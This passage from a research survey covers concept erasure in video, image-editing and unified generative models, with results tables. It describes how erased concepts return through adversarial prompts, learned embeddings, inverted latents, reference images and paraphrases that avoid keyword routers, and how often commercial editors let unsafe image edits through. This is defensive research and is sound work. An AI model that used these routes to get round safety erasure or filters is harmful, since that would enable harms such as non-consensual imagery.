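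Researchers have confirmed that video models have routes through which information could pass between frames. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) examines 34 attention heads, the parallel attention operations within a layer, from two training runs. By the end of training, 20 attended mainly to their own frame and 13 to a neighbouring frame. The attention maps don't show whether these heads copy content into the video. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) reports that, in a model that generates frames in order, most attention across frames occurs in the early layers, while late layers mostly refine each frame separately.

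Fan and colleagues came closest to testing the whole explanation when they removed parts of EraseAnything++. The concept returned in later frames when they removed the constraint on attention across the clip, and it leaked and spread when they removed erasure in the first frame. But removing a training loss can also weaken erasure in general, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of attention between frames. A direct test would be to block that attention in an erased model and check whether the concept still returns. Xie and colleagues propose the attention explanation without running such a test, and the FADE experiments don't include one either. A simpler possible explanation is that some poses and movements match the erased description poorly, so a uniform correction is too weak in those frames.

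### How FADE works

FADE's main experiments use Wan2.1, a video transformer that still has separate cross-attention layers. FADE first edits the key and value matrices in these layers, using a formula similar to UCE's with two changes for video. This edit redirects all the target concepts at once and takes about a minute.

As one change, FADE averages the embedding of the concept's name with those of four phrases about motion, because a phrase such as "parachute drifting" has a different embedding from "parachute" alone.

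The other makes the edit's strength depend on the timestep, because using the edited matrices at full strength throughout makes textures too sharp. At each step, the model uses the blend

$$W_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,W^{\text{old}} + \alpha_t\,W^{\text{edit}}.$$

On a timestep scale where 1 is pure noise and 0 is the finished video, $\alpha_t$ stays at 1 until timestep 0.4, then falls smoothly to a value of 0.2. At timestep 0.2, $\alpha_t$ is 0.6.

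This edit alone leaves the targets largely visible. FADE therefore trains a small adapter for each concept, which adds the following to a feed-forward layer in every block:

$$B_0D_0x + B_1\big(\phi(f,t)\odot D_1x\big).$$

Each $D$ compresses the activation $x$ to a few numbers, and each $B$ expands them. The first term is the same for every frame. In the second term, a gate $\phi$ multiplies the compressed numbers by values between 0 and 1 that depend on the frame's position $f$ and the timestep $t$. If the gate is 0.2 at the start of the clip and 0.8 in the middle, this part of the correction is four times as strong in the middle.

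Training uses ESD's negative-guidance target, with the model from the first stage as the frozen copy. An additional loss averages the error over the three latent frames, out of five, with the largest errors. If the errors are 0.1 in four frames and 0.9 in the fifth, this average is about 0.37, compared with 0.26 over all five. In pilot runs, averaging all the frames didn't close the reactivation gap, and using only the worst frame made training unstable. Two more losses preserve the model's predictions for neutral prompts and for the other erased concepts, and discourage sudden changes in the gate between frames.

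The gate doesn't depend on what a frame shows, which is an important limitation. All clips with the same concept get the same schedule, so the gate should help most when the concept tends to return at similar positions. CleanVideo's modules, by contrast, respond to each token's activations.

At generation time, a router compares the prompt's tokens with the names of the erased concepts and switches on the adapters for any that match. Most harmless prompts activate no adapters. The developers didn't test attacks designed to evade the router.

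### One concept or many

The main test erased ten object classes, five painters' styles and nudity from a single model. The table gives the classifier's average score for nine of the objects, because Wan2.1 couldn't generate the tenth, a tench (a type of fish). FVD (Fréchet Video Distance), the video counterpart of FID, was measured on neutral prompts.

| Method on Wan2.1 | Erased objects (%) | FVD |
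|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.8 | 147.3 |
| UCE | 71.6 | 181.2 |
| T2VUnlearning | 65.7 | 215.8 |
| ESD-u | 63.5 | 253.9 |
| Refusal vector | 60.1 | 184.9 |
| MACE | 54.0 | 210.1 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5 | 203.4 |
| FADE | 4.9 | 158.8 |

The comparison favors FADE because it required erasing all the objects from one model, while the developers of the older video methods tested them on one target at a time. T2VUnlearning erased single objects far more thoroughly in its developers' own test on CogVideoX-2B than it did here. The FADE paper gives no single-object scores for the older methods. FADE scored 3.1% with one object and 4.9% with ten, while its FVD rose from 151.2 to 158.8. For prompts that named two erased objects, FADE averaged 4.0% and VideoEraser 12.9%.

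FADE has also erased more people at once than the older video methods have been tested on. After it erased 30 celebrities together, a detector recognised them in 6.4% of frames, down from 88.6%. Recognition of ten other celebrities fell from 90.8% to 86.1%.

Nudity was harder to remove. NudeNet flagged 84% of frames on I2P prompts before erasure and 19% after, compared with 42% for VideoEraser. The 84% rate before erasure is far above Stable Diffusion 1.4's on the same prompts, so the detector settings probably differ. Ring-A-Bell's adversarial prompts still succeeded 21.6% of the time, down from 93.3%.

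FADE also works without separate cross-attention. CogVideoX-2B uses the same key and value matrices for text and video tokens, so FADE's formula changes how the model processes both. The average for five erased objects fell from 81.5% to 6.3%, and FVD rose by only 8.4%, whereas fine-tuning shared matrices reduced Z-Image's pictures to noise. FVD rose more, by 17.2%, in HunyuanVideo-1.5, which has separate matrices.

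### What each part of FADE adds

| Version | Erased objects (%) | Reactivation gap | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FADE | 4.9 | 2.7 | 158.8 |
| No gate, same correction in every frame | 4.2 | 8.5 | 182.6 |
| No closed-form edit | 17.1 | 8.2 | 225.0 |
| One adapter for all 16 concepts, no router | 1.8 | 0.9 | 729.1 |

On average, the version without the gate erases slightly better than the full method, but its worst frame typically scores 12.7%, compared with 7.6% with the gate. These worst-frame scores are the average plus the gap. The shared adapter has the smallest gap, but it ruins the videos.

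Removing either of the gate's two inputs also worsened the results. The average rose to 7.5% and FVD to 220.3 with only the frame's position, and to 6.1% and 204.2 with only the timestep. No experiment removes only the motion phrases or only the changing edit strength, so their individual contributions are unknown.

FADE takes about four hours to train each adapter, and two active adapters slow generation by 4.5%.

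### Erasing an action but keeping the actor

A raised leg in a single frame could be part of a kick, a dance or a stretch, so to erase kicking, a method has to change the movement across frames while preserving the person and the setting.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, first looked for a place in Wan2.1 where a motion could be erased. When they set the verb's text vectors to zero in cross-attention, an automatic motion score fell by 0.70 on average for six actions, although it didn't fall for "punch". When they disabled the temporal position encoding, which tells the transformer which frame a token belongs to, the videos became almost still and lost even their camera movement. Because the position encoding supports all motion, the text offers a more selective way to target one.

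Their method, MUTE, leaves the weights unchanged and corrects each denoising step:

1. It replaces the vectors for the action word, such as "kicks", with the average of all the prompt's token vectors. The words for the people and the scene stay in place.
2. It predicts the velocity with the original prompt and with the altered one. The difference $d$ estimates what the action word contributes.
3. It divides the size of $d$ at each location by the largest size anywhere in the clip, which gives a mask $M$ between 0 and 1.
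4. It subtracts the masked difference before applying classifier-free guidance:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \alpha\,M \odot d.$$

The default strength $\alpha$ is 5. Suppose the velocity at the kicking foot is 1.0 with the original prompt and 0.8 with the altered one. If this is the largest difference in the clip, $M$ is 1 and the new velocity is 1.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. On a wall where the difference is 0.01, $M$ is 0.05 and the correction is only 0.0025. At the foot, MUTE therefore changes the velocity five times as much as removing the verb would. Liu and Zhang justify the extra strength on the grounds that other words in the prompt can also carry part of the action.

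Across 20 motions on Wan2.1, MUTE lowered the motion score by 1.24 on average, compared with 1.09 for VideoEraser, 0.50 for T2VUnlearning and 0.33 for ESD. It worked best on "punch", with a drop of 3.81, while the score for "choke" rose by 0.40. On CogVideoX-2B, the average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.61, and the scores for six of the 20 motions rose.

These scores are weak evidence. With up to three prompts per motion, results vary widely. In a smaller test on the same model, the score for "punch" rose by 0.08 instead of falling by 3.81. Replacing $d$ with a random direction of the same size kept about 65% of the effect on five motions, so much of the drop may come from disturbing the video in general. MUTE also changes the frames a great deal. Structural similarity (SSIM) between edited and unedited clips was 0.31, where identical frames score 1. Removing the mask barely changed these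 measurements but caused visible artifacts in the background.

A human study gives better support. Seventeen volunteers compared MUTE with VideoEraser on one clip per motion without knowing which was which. They preferred MUTE's suppression of the action in 57.9% of judgements and VideoEraser's in 12.1%, with the rest undecided. For visual quality, they preferred MUTE in 82.4% and VideoEraser in 7.6%.

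MUTE does nothing unless the prompt contains the target word. If that word were "kick", a prompt asking for someone to drive a foot into a door would pass unchanged. The extra prediction at each step makes generation about 47% slower.

### FOMO: motion-sensitive heads and a protected scene

Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO*, train the replacement into HunyuanVideo. The developer supplies a pair of prompts, such as "A video of a person running" and the same sentence with "walking". FOMO then finds where the motion appears:

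1. In each selected block, it ranks the attention heads by how much their outputs differ between frames, relative to how much they vary within a frame. It keeps the top five.
2. In every frame, it finds the patch that matches the action word most closely.
3. It compares the head's output at that patch with its outputs elsewhere in the frame. Similar patches receive high values in a mask $M$.

Suppose a head outputs 1.0 and 1.2 for two patches in one frame, and 3.0 and 3.2 in the next. It ranks high because its outputs differ much more between frames than within them. A head that outputs 1.0 and 3.0 in both frames ranks low. Camera movement could also produce a high rank, so the ranking only measures how sensitive a head is to change between frames. The action word is needed to identify the particular motion.

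Training adjusts a LoRA on the text queries and keys in the dual-stream blocks. It moves the attention output for the unwanted prompt towards

$$H_{\text{target}} = H_{\text{unwanted}} + \alpha\,M \odot (H_{\text{safe}} - H_{\text{unwanted}}).$$

With a strength $\alpha$ of 5, an unwanted output of 2.0 and a safe output of 1.8, the target is 1.1 for a patch with a mask value of 0.9 and stays at 2.0 where the mask is 0. A preservation loss keeps the attention values outside the mask close to the original model's, but it applies only at the first of 30 denoising steps, the step that shapes the overall layout.

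A vision-language model judged whether each clip still showed the motion.

| Erased motion | Replacement | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Walking | 100 | 20 |
| Jumping | Standing still | 85 | 0 |
| Dancing | Standing still | 100 | 10 |
| Fighting | Talking calmly | 95 | 0 |
| Brandishing a knife | Holding the knife down | 100 | 45 |
| Sticking out the tongue | Keeping the mouth closed | 100 | 0 |

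The average fell from 96.7% to 12.5%. The knife may have been the hardest case because it stays in the person's hand and only the gesture changes. The share of clips with substantial movement also fell, from 73% to 40%, which is expected when the replacement is standing still. The motion experiments don't compare against other erasure methods or test whether a model can still show jumping after running is erased.

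Protecting the scene has a clear drawback, which Rudnik and colleagues measured for nudity. The similarity score compares each edited video with the original, and 1 means no change.

| Training on HunyuanVideo | Unsafe clips (%) | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80 | 1.00 |
| ESD | 4 | 0.24 |
| FOMO without preservation | 4 | 0.54 |
| FOMO with preservation outside the mask | 26 | 0.68 |
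| FOMO with preservation everywhere | 44 | 0.69 |

Without the mask, the loss would protect the whole frame, including the nudity. But even with the mask, using the loss leaves more than six times as many unsafe clips as training without the loss.

FOMO's stated limitation is erasing concepts that involve the whole situation, which a mask can't easily isolate. In one example, police and bystanders surround a body in the street. After erasure, the body is gone and the people no longer look at where it lay. If the rest of the scene had stayed unchanged, the crowd would be staring at empty ground. In another example, a masked man breaks into a house, and after erasure a woman welcomes him inside. Racism, which often depends on how people treat one another, was the hardest of five additional safety categories to erase. It remained in 28.9% of clips, down from 57.8%, while violence fell from 59.0%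 to 7.8%.

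## Can a reference image bring an erased concept back?

A reference image can bring an erased concept back in Stable Diffusion 1.4. When generation started from noise computed from a picture of the concept, three erased versions of the model reproduced the concept in more than 90% of images. Newer editing models accept images directly, and no published test seems to measure whether erasure holds in these models. Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, trains its editing models to resist some misuse of uploaded images but hasn't published the details.

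### How a picture enters the model

FLUX.1 Kontext is a version of Flux that edits pictures and places their subjects in new scenes. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe how it takes in a reference image:

1. The autoencoder turns the reference image into a latent, which becomes a series of image tokens.
2. The model appends these to the tokens of the image it is generating.
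3. Every token has a position made of three numbers. The patch in row 3 and column 5 is (0, 3, 5) in the new image and (1, 3, 5) in the reference, so the model can relate the two places without mixing up the images.
4. Both sets of tokens go through the network together, and joint attention lets each patch of the new image draw on the prompt and the reference.

Image-to-video models usually use the uploaded picture as the clip's first frame. In a common design, the network receives that frame's latent at every denoising step, along with the noisy latents of the whole clip.

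Either way, the reference image influences the output without going through the text. Suppose a patch of the new image puts 0.5 of its attention on the reference, 0.3 on the rest of the new image and 0.2 on the word "Pikachu". Blocking the word removes only the 0.2. If the prompt uses "this character" instead, there is no name to block.

EraseAnything, Z-Erase and Uni-AdaVD change only the text side of a transformer, so the weights that process a reference image would stay the same, though nobody seems to have tested this. Zhou and colleagues limited Uni-AdaVD's changes to the text side "to better preserve visual priors".

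### Copying, completing and adding

How much erasure can be expected to help depends on what the input already shows.

If a user uploads a photo of a beach and asks for Pikachu on the sand, the model has to draw the character from what it learned in training. Erasure should stop this about as well as it stops a text-only prompt. The same should hold for undressing a clothed person in a photo, because the photo doesn't contain the nudity.

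If the photo shows only Pikachu's ears and the user asks for the rest, the model has to fill in the missing parts from what its weights encode. Erasure could stop this only if it removed the model's knowledge of what Pikachu looks like, not just the link to the name. The model also has to fill in some details when a user requests a new viewpoint. For example, one of Kontext's sample instructions is to show two cartoon birds from behind, a view the reference doesn't include.

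If the reference image shows all of Pikachu and the user asks for sunglasses, the model only has to copy the character. It can do that even after Pikachu has been erased, just as it can copy a face that wasn't in its training data. To block the edit, the model would have to recognise Pikachu and avoid reproducing it, which requires retaining some information about the concept. A filter on uploaded images seems better suited to blocking these edits.

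Commercial systems don't yet filter images reliably. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four editing systems 330 unsafe images with neutral instructions, such as improving the picture quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 24.2% of these requests and GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 22.4%. When the instruction itself was harmful, the two models blocked 87.1% and 81.6%, respectively. Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor blocked 12.0% of the requests with neutral instructions, while a local copy of the open model behind it blocked none.

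Sexual images were an exception, with the GPT system allowing 14.8% of edits to unsafe images in this category and 60.4% of edits to safe ones across all instructions. The test records whether a system allowed each request, not what the resulting picture showed. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that it is debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent photo.

### M-ErasureBench: pictures turned into other inputs

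Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested how far erasure depends on the prompt. They erased ten classes, such as airplanes and dogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that also trains against adversarial prompts. An object detector then checked the images for the erased concept. Besides text, the benchmark uses two kinds of input made from reference images:

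- A learned embedding is a vector that stands in for a word. An optimiser adjusts it until it makes the model draw something like the reference image.
- An inverted latent is an estimate of the noise from which the sampler would produce the reference image. It comes from running the sampler backwards.

Someone with the erased model's weights can compute either input on that model, and someone without them can use the original Stable Diffusion instead. The table gives the percentage of images that contained the erased concept. The rows for inverted latents use an empty prompt.

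| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial text prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Latent inverted on the erased model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Latent inverted on the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the alignment between text and images without fully erasing the concept. The learned embeddings are the better evidence for this because they are too small to store the picture in detail. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, compared with 16,384 in the latent of a standard image, so the erased network must still supply much of the airplane.

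Inverted latents mostly test whether the network can copy the reference image. Suppose one number in the image's latent is 2. With the original network, inversion to noise lowers it by 3, to −1, and denoising adds the 3 back. If erasure changes the predictions so that inversion lowers the number by only 1, denoising adds 1 back and still returns 2. As long as the network makes similar predictions in both directions, the picture comes back, whether or not the network has any representation of what it shows.

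Reproducing the concept is harder for the erased model when the latent comes from the original model, because it has to reverse steps that a different network computed. The model erased with UCE still reproduced the concept in 95.2% of images, probably because the prompt was empty and UCE changes only how the model processes words. With inverted latents, erasure worked best when the prompt named the concept, but the concept still appeared in more than half of images when the latent came from the erased model.

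The benchmark comes with a defence called IRECE, which works during generation:

1. About a fifth of the way through sampling, it uses cross-attention maps to find the region that responds most to the concept's name.
2. It replaces the latent in that region with fresh noise.
3. The erased model continues from there and fills the gap.

With an empty prompt and latents inverted on the erased model, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. In the example images, airplanes and ships mostly vanish, while something else replaces cats and dogs.

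The paper is inconsistent about where the attention maps come from. In the main text, they come from the original model, which a developer couldn't include in an open release without restoring access to the erased concept. The algorithm in the appendix uses the erased model's own maps when its weights are available.

All of this evidence comes from a U-Net that accepts only text. Kontext keeps a clean copy of the reference image available throughout generation, so copying an erased concept from it should be easier. IRECE might also work less well on Kontext, because it would add noise to the new image but not to the reference tokens, so later steps could copy the concept again.

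### ACE: training erasure to hold during editing

ESD changes the prediction for prompts that name the concept, so it has little effect when the prompt is "add sunglasses". Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, also change the prediction without text, which guidance uses for every prompt. They train it towards the concept:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{none}} + \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{concept}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}}).$$

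The sign is plus because guidance moves away from the prediction without text, so adding Pikachu to that prediction makes guidance move away from Pikachu. Suppose that, on a picture of Pikachu, the original model predicts 0.2 without text, 1.0 for "Pikachu" and 0.9 for "add sunglasses". At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 5.45. With $\eta$ at 1, ACE raises the prediction without text to 1.0, and the guided prediction becomes 1.0 + 7.5 × (0.9 − 1.0) = 0.25.

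This could damage related characters, so ACE subtracts part of the direction of a randomly chosen related concept from the target. Another loss keeps the predictions for related concepts close to the original ones.

Wang and colleagues erased cartoon characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They then edited pictures of the characters with LEDITS++, an existing editing tool, using instructions such as "sunglasses". The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how closely the images match the character's name.

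| Method | Generation, erased | Generation, related | Editing, erased | Editing, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| ESD | 0.227 | 0.276 | 0.306 | 0.307 |
| MACE | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.303 | 0.304 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.166 | 0.209 | 0.310 | 0.311 |
| ACE | 0.175 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 0.303 |

AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, removes the characters most thoroughly from generated images but has no effect on editing. ACE lowers the score by 0.126 in generation but only 0.034 in editing, a modest effect on copying, which is the hardest case for erasure. For nudity, the paper shows examples in which ACE prevents the model from filling a masked part of a person's body with exposed skin, a task closer to completing an image than to copying one.

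ACE needs a separate prediction without text when it generates an image, so it wouldn't work in this form on the open version of Kontext, which is guidance-distilled. A developer could apply ACE before distillation, but there seem to be no published results for that.

### What Black Forest Labs says about image inputs

The Kontext paper describes the model's safety training in one sentence, which mentions "classifier-based filtering and adversarial training" against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

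In its safety statement for the open version, which NVIDIA reproduces on its page for the model, the company describes several rounds of fine-tuning that work by "inhibiting certain behaviors and concepts in the trained model". The company says this can help prevent a user from "transforming an uploaded image into synthetic CSAM or NCII". Outside testers examined 21 checkpoints of Kontext, using text prompts with and without uploaded images.

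The model card for *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, part of Black Forest Labs' newer FLUX.2 family, describes fine-tuning against "both text-to-image (T2I) and image-to-image (I2I) attacks". Its wording this time, "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model", is close to a definition of concept erasure. The card doesn't give the loss or say which weights changed. Outside testers also tried several reference images at once.

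Black Forest Labs hired a testing firm, Cinder, which used nearly 4,000 prompts on FLUX.2 and competing open models, and human labellers judged the outputs. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, and that the released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models.

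Many of the image tests asked the model to undress someone in an uploaded photo, so they mainly concern adding nudity that the photo lacks. Erasure should help most in this case, and the results suggest that training can make a large difference in a flow-matching transformer. However, Black Forest Labs gives no separate figure for image inputs, so the reduction could be smaller for them than for text. The comparison with competitors also mixes models tested on both kinds of input with models tested on only one. The company adds that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as further fine-tuning by users.

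### Image-to-video models

There appears to be no published erasure method for image-to-video models, and no test of whether an erased concept returns through the first frame. Existing video methods address text-to-video generation. Li and colleagues, for example, designed FADE for "text-conditioned video diffusion transformers".

Text-side edits would probably do little if the first frame already shows the concept. CLEAR, for instance, works entirely in the text encoder, which the frame doesn't pass through. An edit to the video network might still spoil later frames, because the model has to generate whatever the first frame doesn't show, such as Pikachu's back when it turns around. Similarly, if a clothed person in the first frame undresses later, the model has to generate the nudity, and erasing nudity from the video network might still prevent that.

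The closest existing defence is *ConceptGuard* (2025), which protects models that generate video from a text prompt and an image. It checks both inputs for risky concepts, suppresses them in the prompt and uses Kontext to edit the image before the video model receives it. This directly addresses copying from the image, but it does not remove the concepts from the video model itself.

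## What does erasure mean in a model that both understands and generates images?

A unified model can both recognise a concept in an image and generate images of it, so its developer has to decide which ability to erase. The tests of EAR, Obliviate and Z-Erase on such models mainly measure generation. Experiments on models that interpret images but don't generate them suggest that one ability can be erased without the others. One method nearly eliminated visual recognition of a set of concepts but left most of the model's written knowledge about them intact.

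### Three ways to combine reading and drawing

Liquid and Emu3 each use a single transformer to predict both text and image tokens. Liquid generates an image by continuing a text prompt with image tokens, and describes an image by continuing its tokens with text. Shakibania and colleagues edited Emu3-Gen, a variant of Emu3 fine-tuned for image generation.

Janus-Pro has one encoder for reading images and another for generating them, because the two tasks conflict when they share an encoder. It also has separate output layers for text and image tokens. Both tasks use the same language model between the encoders and the output layers.

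BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0 join a language model to a diffusion or flow generator. They produce text one token at a time and images by gradual denoising. *UniSAFE*, a safety benchmark for unified models (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), calls this design hybrid.

The location of an edit limits which abilities it can change. In Janus-Pro, an edit to the image output layer can't affect written answers, and an edit to the encoder that reads images can't affect pictures drawn from text. An edit to the shared language model could affect both, and both erasure methods for Janus-Pro edit this part. EAR, by Fan and colleagues, mainly trains the language model's query, key and value matrices. Obliviate adds a LoRA throughout the language model and leaves both image encoders frozen.

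### Which ability should the developer erase?

Besides drawing a concept and recognising it, a unified model can describe it in words. The best combination depends on the reason for erasing the concept:

| Reason for erasure | Drawing | Recognising | Describing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing nude or gory images | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Respecting an artist's opt-out | Remove | Usually keep | Usually keep |
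| Protecting a private person | Remove | Remove | Remove |

A model needs to recognize content to moderate it. If it can't tell that an uploaded photo shows nudity, it can't warn the user or refuse to edit the photo. But a model that can recognize a private person puts that person at risk, because a stranger could upload a photo and ask who is in it.

A unified model that can still describe an erased concept might help users get around the erasure. In the EMMA tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, long descriptions brought back many objects that the erased model no longer drew by name. A unified model could write such a description itself. A user might ask it to describe a parachute without using the word, then ask it to draw the result, so the drawing request would not contain the erased name. This risk is an inference from separate findings about description and drawing, and it needs a direct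 test on an erased unified model.

Existing formulations of unlearning treat reading and drawing separately. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, survey both kinds. For models that read images, one approach penalises the similarity $S(x,c)$ between an image $x$ and an unwanted concept $c$ when it exceeds a threshold $m$. Such a penalty can take the form

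$$\max(0,\; S(x,c)-m).$$

If the similarity is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3, the penalty is 0.5. For diffusion models, the loss instead changes the noise prediction when the prompt names the concept, as in ESD. Neither loss directly constrains the ability that the other targets. A developer who wants to remove both abilities for the concept from a unified model would probably need both losses, plus losses that preserve reading and drawing for other concepts.

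### What the erasure experiments measured

Fan and colleagues name FID and the CLIP score as their measures of preservation for EAR. Both assess generated images, so they can't show whether Janus-Pro still recognises a church after EAR stops it from generating one.

Shakibania and colleagues tested image understanding only in general. They ran Janus-Pro on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in a picture, before and after erasing up to five object classes. The score was 87.83 before erasure and about 87.5 afterwards, which is good evidence that the edits didn't broadly damage the model's ability to read images. But POPE wasn't built around the erased objects, such as the tench and the parachute, so a model could lose the ability to recognise a tench without any visible change in its score.

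Obliviate's loss applies only to predictions of image tokens, which is some reason to expect that the model can still recognize an erased concept. However, the same language model makes those predictions and answers questions, so the loss alone doesn't guarantee this.

Jiang and colleagues report how well Z-Erase, their method for single-stream models, removes nudity from HunyuanImage-3.0 on the I2P prompts. They compare it with EraseAnything and with DiT-Localization, which replaces the prompt's text vectors with empty ones in the layers that respond most to the concept.

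| Method on HunyuanImage-3.0 | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 628 | 23.1 | 31.2 |
| DiT-Localization | 306 | 36.7 | 26.3 |
| EraseAnything | 231 | 24.0 | 29.9 |
| Z-Erase | 145 | 23.6 | 30.8 |

With the same settings as on Z-Image, Z-Erase removed 77% of detections, about the same share as on that model. It was less selective with ordinary objects. The CLIP score fell from 28.6 to 24.3 for erased objects, but it also fell from 31.5 to 27.9 for preserved ones. Artistic styles were easier to separate. Their score fell from 32.1 to 26.2 for erased styles and from 28.3 to 27.0 for preserved ones.

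All these measurements are of generated images, so they don't show whether the edited model can still identify nudity in a photo or discuss it in text. Z-Erase's LoRA acts only on text tokens. If it stayed active during a conversation, it could change how the model processes the words in a question, even if the model processed the picture as before.

A company that hosts the model could avoid this by turning the LoRA on only when the model generates images, since the LoRA has to stay separate from the shared weights anyway.

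### Removing an association or removing a concept

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes partial forgetting more precisely, for models that read images but don't generate them, by distinguishing between removing an association and removing a concept. If a model no longer recognises the Eiffel Tower in photos but still answers written questions about it, it has lost the association between the tower's appearance and facts about it. If it fails at both, it has lost the concept.

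They tested nine unlearning methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They trained the models on five examples of each concept and tested them on ten others. Some questions included a picture, while others named the concept without one. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on single-choice questions, in percent.

| Method | Erased, with image | Erased, text only | Preserved, with image | Preserved, text only |
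|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.82 | 86.32 | 86.69 | 85.25 |
| RMU | 2.48 | 83.91 | 84.34 | 85.28 |
| SCRUB | 3.07 | 41.22 | 84.11 | 87.04 |
| GADiff | 13.91 | 31.10 | 56.70 | 68.09 |

RMU pushes the model's activations for unwanted concepts towards a random vector and keeps those for other concepts near their original values. It almost eliminated correct answers about pictures but barely affected written knowledge. SCRUB trains the model's outputs to differ from a frozen copy's on unwanted concepts and match them on others. It removed more written knowledge, though Chew and colleagues still class it as removing the association. GADiff makes correct answers about unwanted concepts less likely while training on correct answers about preserved ones. It came closer to removing whole concepts but badly damaged preserved knowledge.

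RMU's score of 2.48% is far below the roughly 25% that random guessing would achieve if each question had four options. This suggests that the model avoided the correct option or stopped giving usable answers, rather than simply failing to recognise the concepts. These failures could have different consequences for moderation, because a model that avoids naming a concept may still carry information about it internally.

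Chew and colleagues found that forgetting transferred less well to new examples when questions included images than when they used only text. A model can learn to fail on the photos in its training set and still recognise the same landmark from another angle. Many earlier benchmarks tested invented people whom researchers had first taught to the model, but Chew and colleagues found that models forgot such recently taught facts faster than knowledge from their original training.

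They also give a mathematical argument that removing original knowledge must damage something else. Let $\gamma$ be the required drop in the score for the unwanted concept, and let $K$ be the largest change in that score per unit of movement in the weights. The weights then have to move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$. Chew and colleagues assume that moving a distance $r$ lowers the score for other concepts by at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu r^2-\varepsilon_0r$, where $\mu$ measures how entangled the knowledge is and $\varepsilon_0$ limits how much small changes can help. When entanglement is strong enough, the minimum damage is

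$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 40 points and $K$ is 20, the weights must move at least 2 units. With $\mu$ at 3 and $\varepsilon_0$ at 1, other knowledge loses at least 6 − 2 = 4 points. This result depends mostly on the assumption about entanglement, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is strong.

These experiments show that a failed recognition test is weak evidence that a model has lost a concept. A unified model with RMU's pattern of results could still write a detailed description of a landmark that it no longer named in photos. The experiments can't show whether removing a model's ability to recognize a concept also removes its ability to draw it, because neither tested model generates images.

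### What unified models do before erasure

Safety benchmarks provide a baseline for how unified models respond to harmful requests. They also suggest that a model that can recognise harm in text may still generate images of it.

UniSAFE contains 6,802 test cases across seven tasks, including drawing, editing and answering questions. Three multimodal models judge the outputs. GPT-5 produced harmful images for 26.4% of text-to-image requests and harmful text for 6.2% of text-only requests. BAGEL's rates were 66.8% and 54.5%, and Janus-Pro's were 64.1% and 50.3%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable when they produce images, although Nexus-GEN, another unified model, had slightly lower rates for images than for text. The image and text tasks also use different sets of harmful targets, so part of the gap may come from differences in the requests rather than the type of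 output.

Lee and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own outputs. Their self-awareness score is the share of cases where the model agrees with the outside judges. Many models scored around 60% but still often produced harmful outputs, which they interpret as a sign that the models recognize harm but don't avoid producing it. The score is too coarse to establish this, because a model whose outputs are 60% harmful can score 60% by calling everything harmful. A clearer measure would be the share of harmful outputs the model identifies, reported with how often it flags harmless ones.

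*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about refusal. On its benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, which has 2,939 malicious requests across seven tasks, Janus-Pro refused 39.8% of requests for harmful text but none of the requests for harmful images. Peng and colleagues attribute this to open models' separate process for generating images, which makes refusal structurally difficult. The language model may be able to write a refusal, but the system always returns an image once it starts generating one.

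BAGEL builds on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but seems to have lost much of its tendency to refuse. Qwen responded safely to 98.1% of malicious text requests, compared with 51.4% for BAGEL. Peng and colleagues also measured the probability that each model's first word would begin a refusal, which was 94.2% for Qwen and less than 0.002% for BAGEL. These comparisons don't show how much of the drop came from adding image generation, since further training of any kind can weaken a model's safety training.

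The next table gives BAGEL's share of safe outputs, in percent. The questions in the middle column contain harmful text alongside a harmless picture.

| Risk category | Answers to harmful questions | Images drawn from text |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | 29.7 | 60.0 |
| Physical and mental harm | 62.3 | 30.0 |
| Unethical activities | 19.4 | 66.7 |
| Privacy leakage | 51.9 | 82.2 |
| Sensitive topics | 47.5 | 73.3 |
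| Overall | 38.6 | 63.6 |

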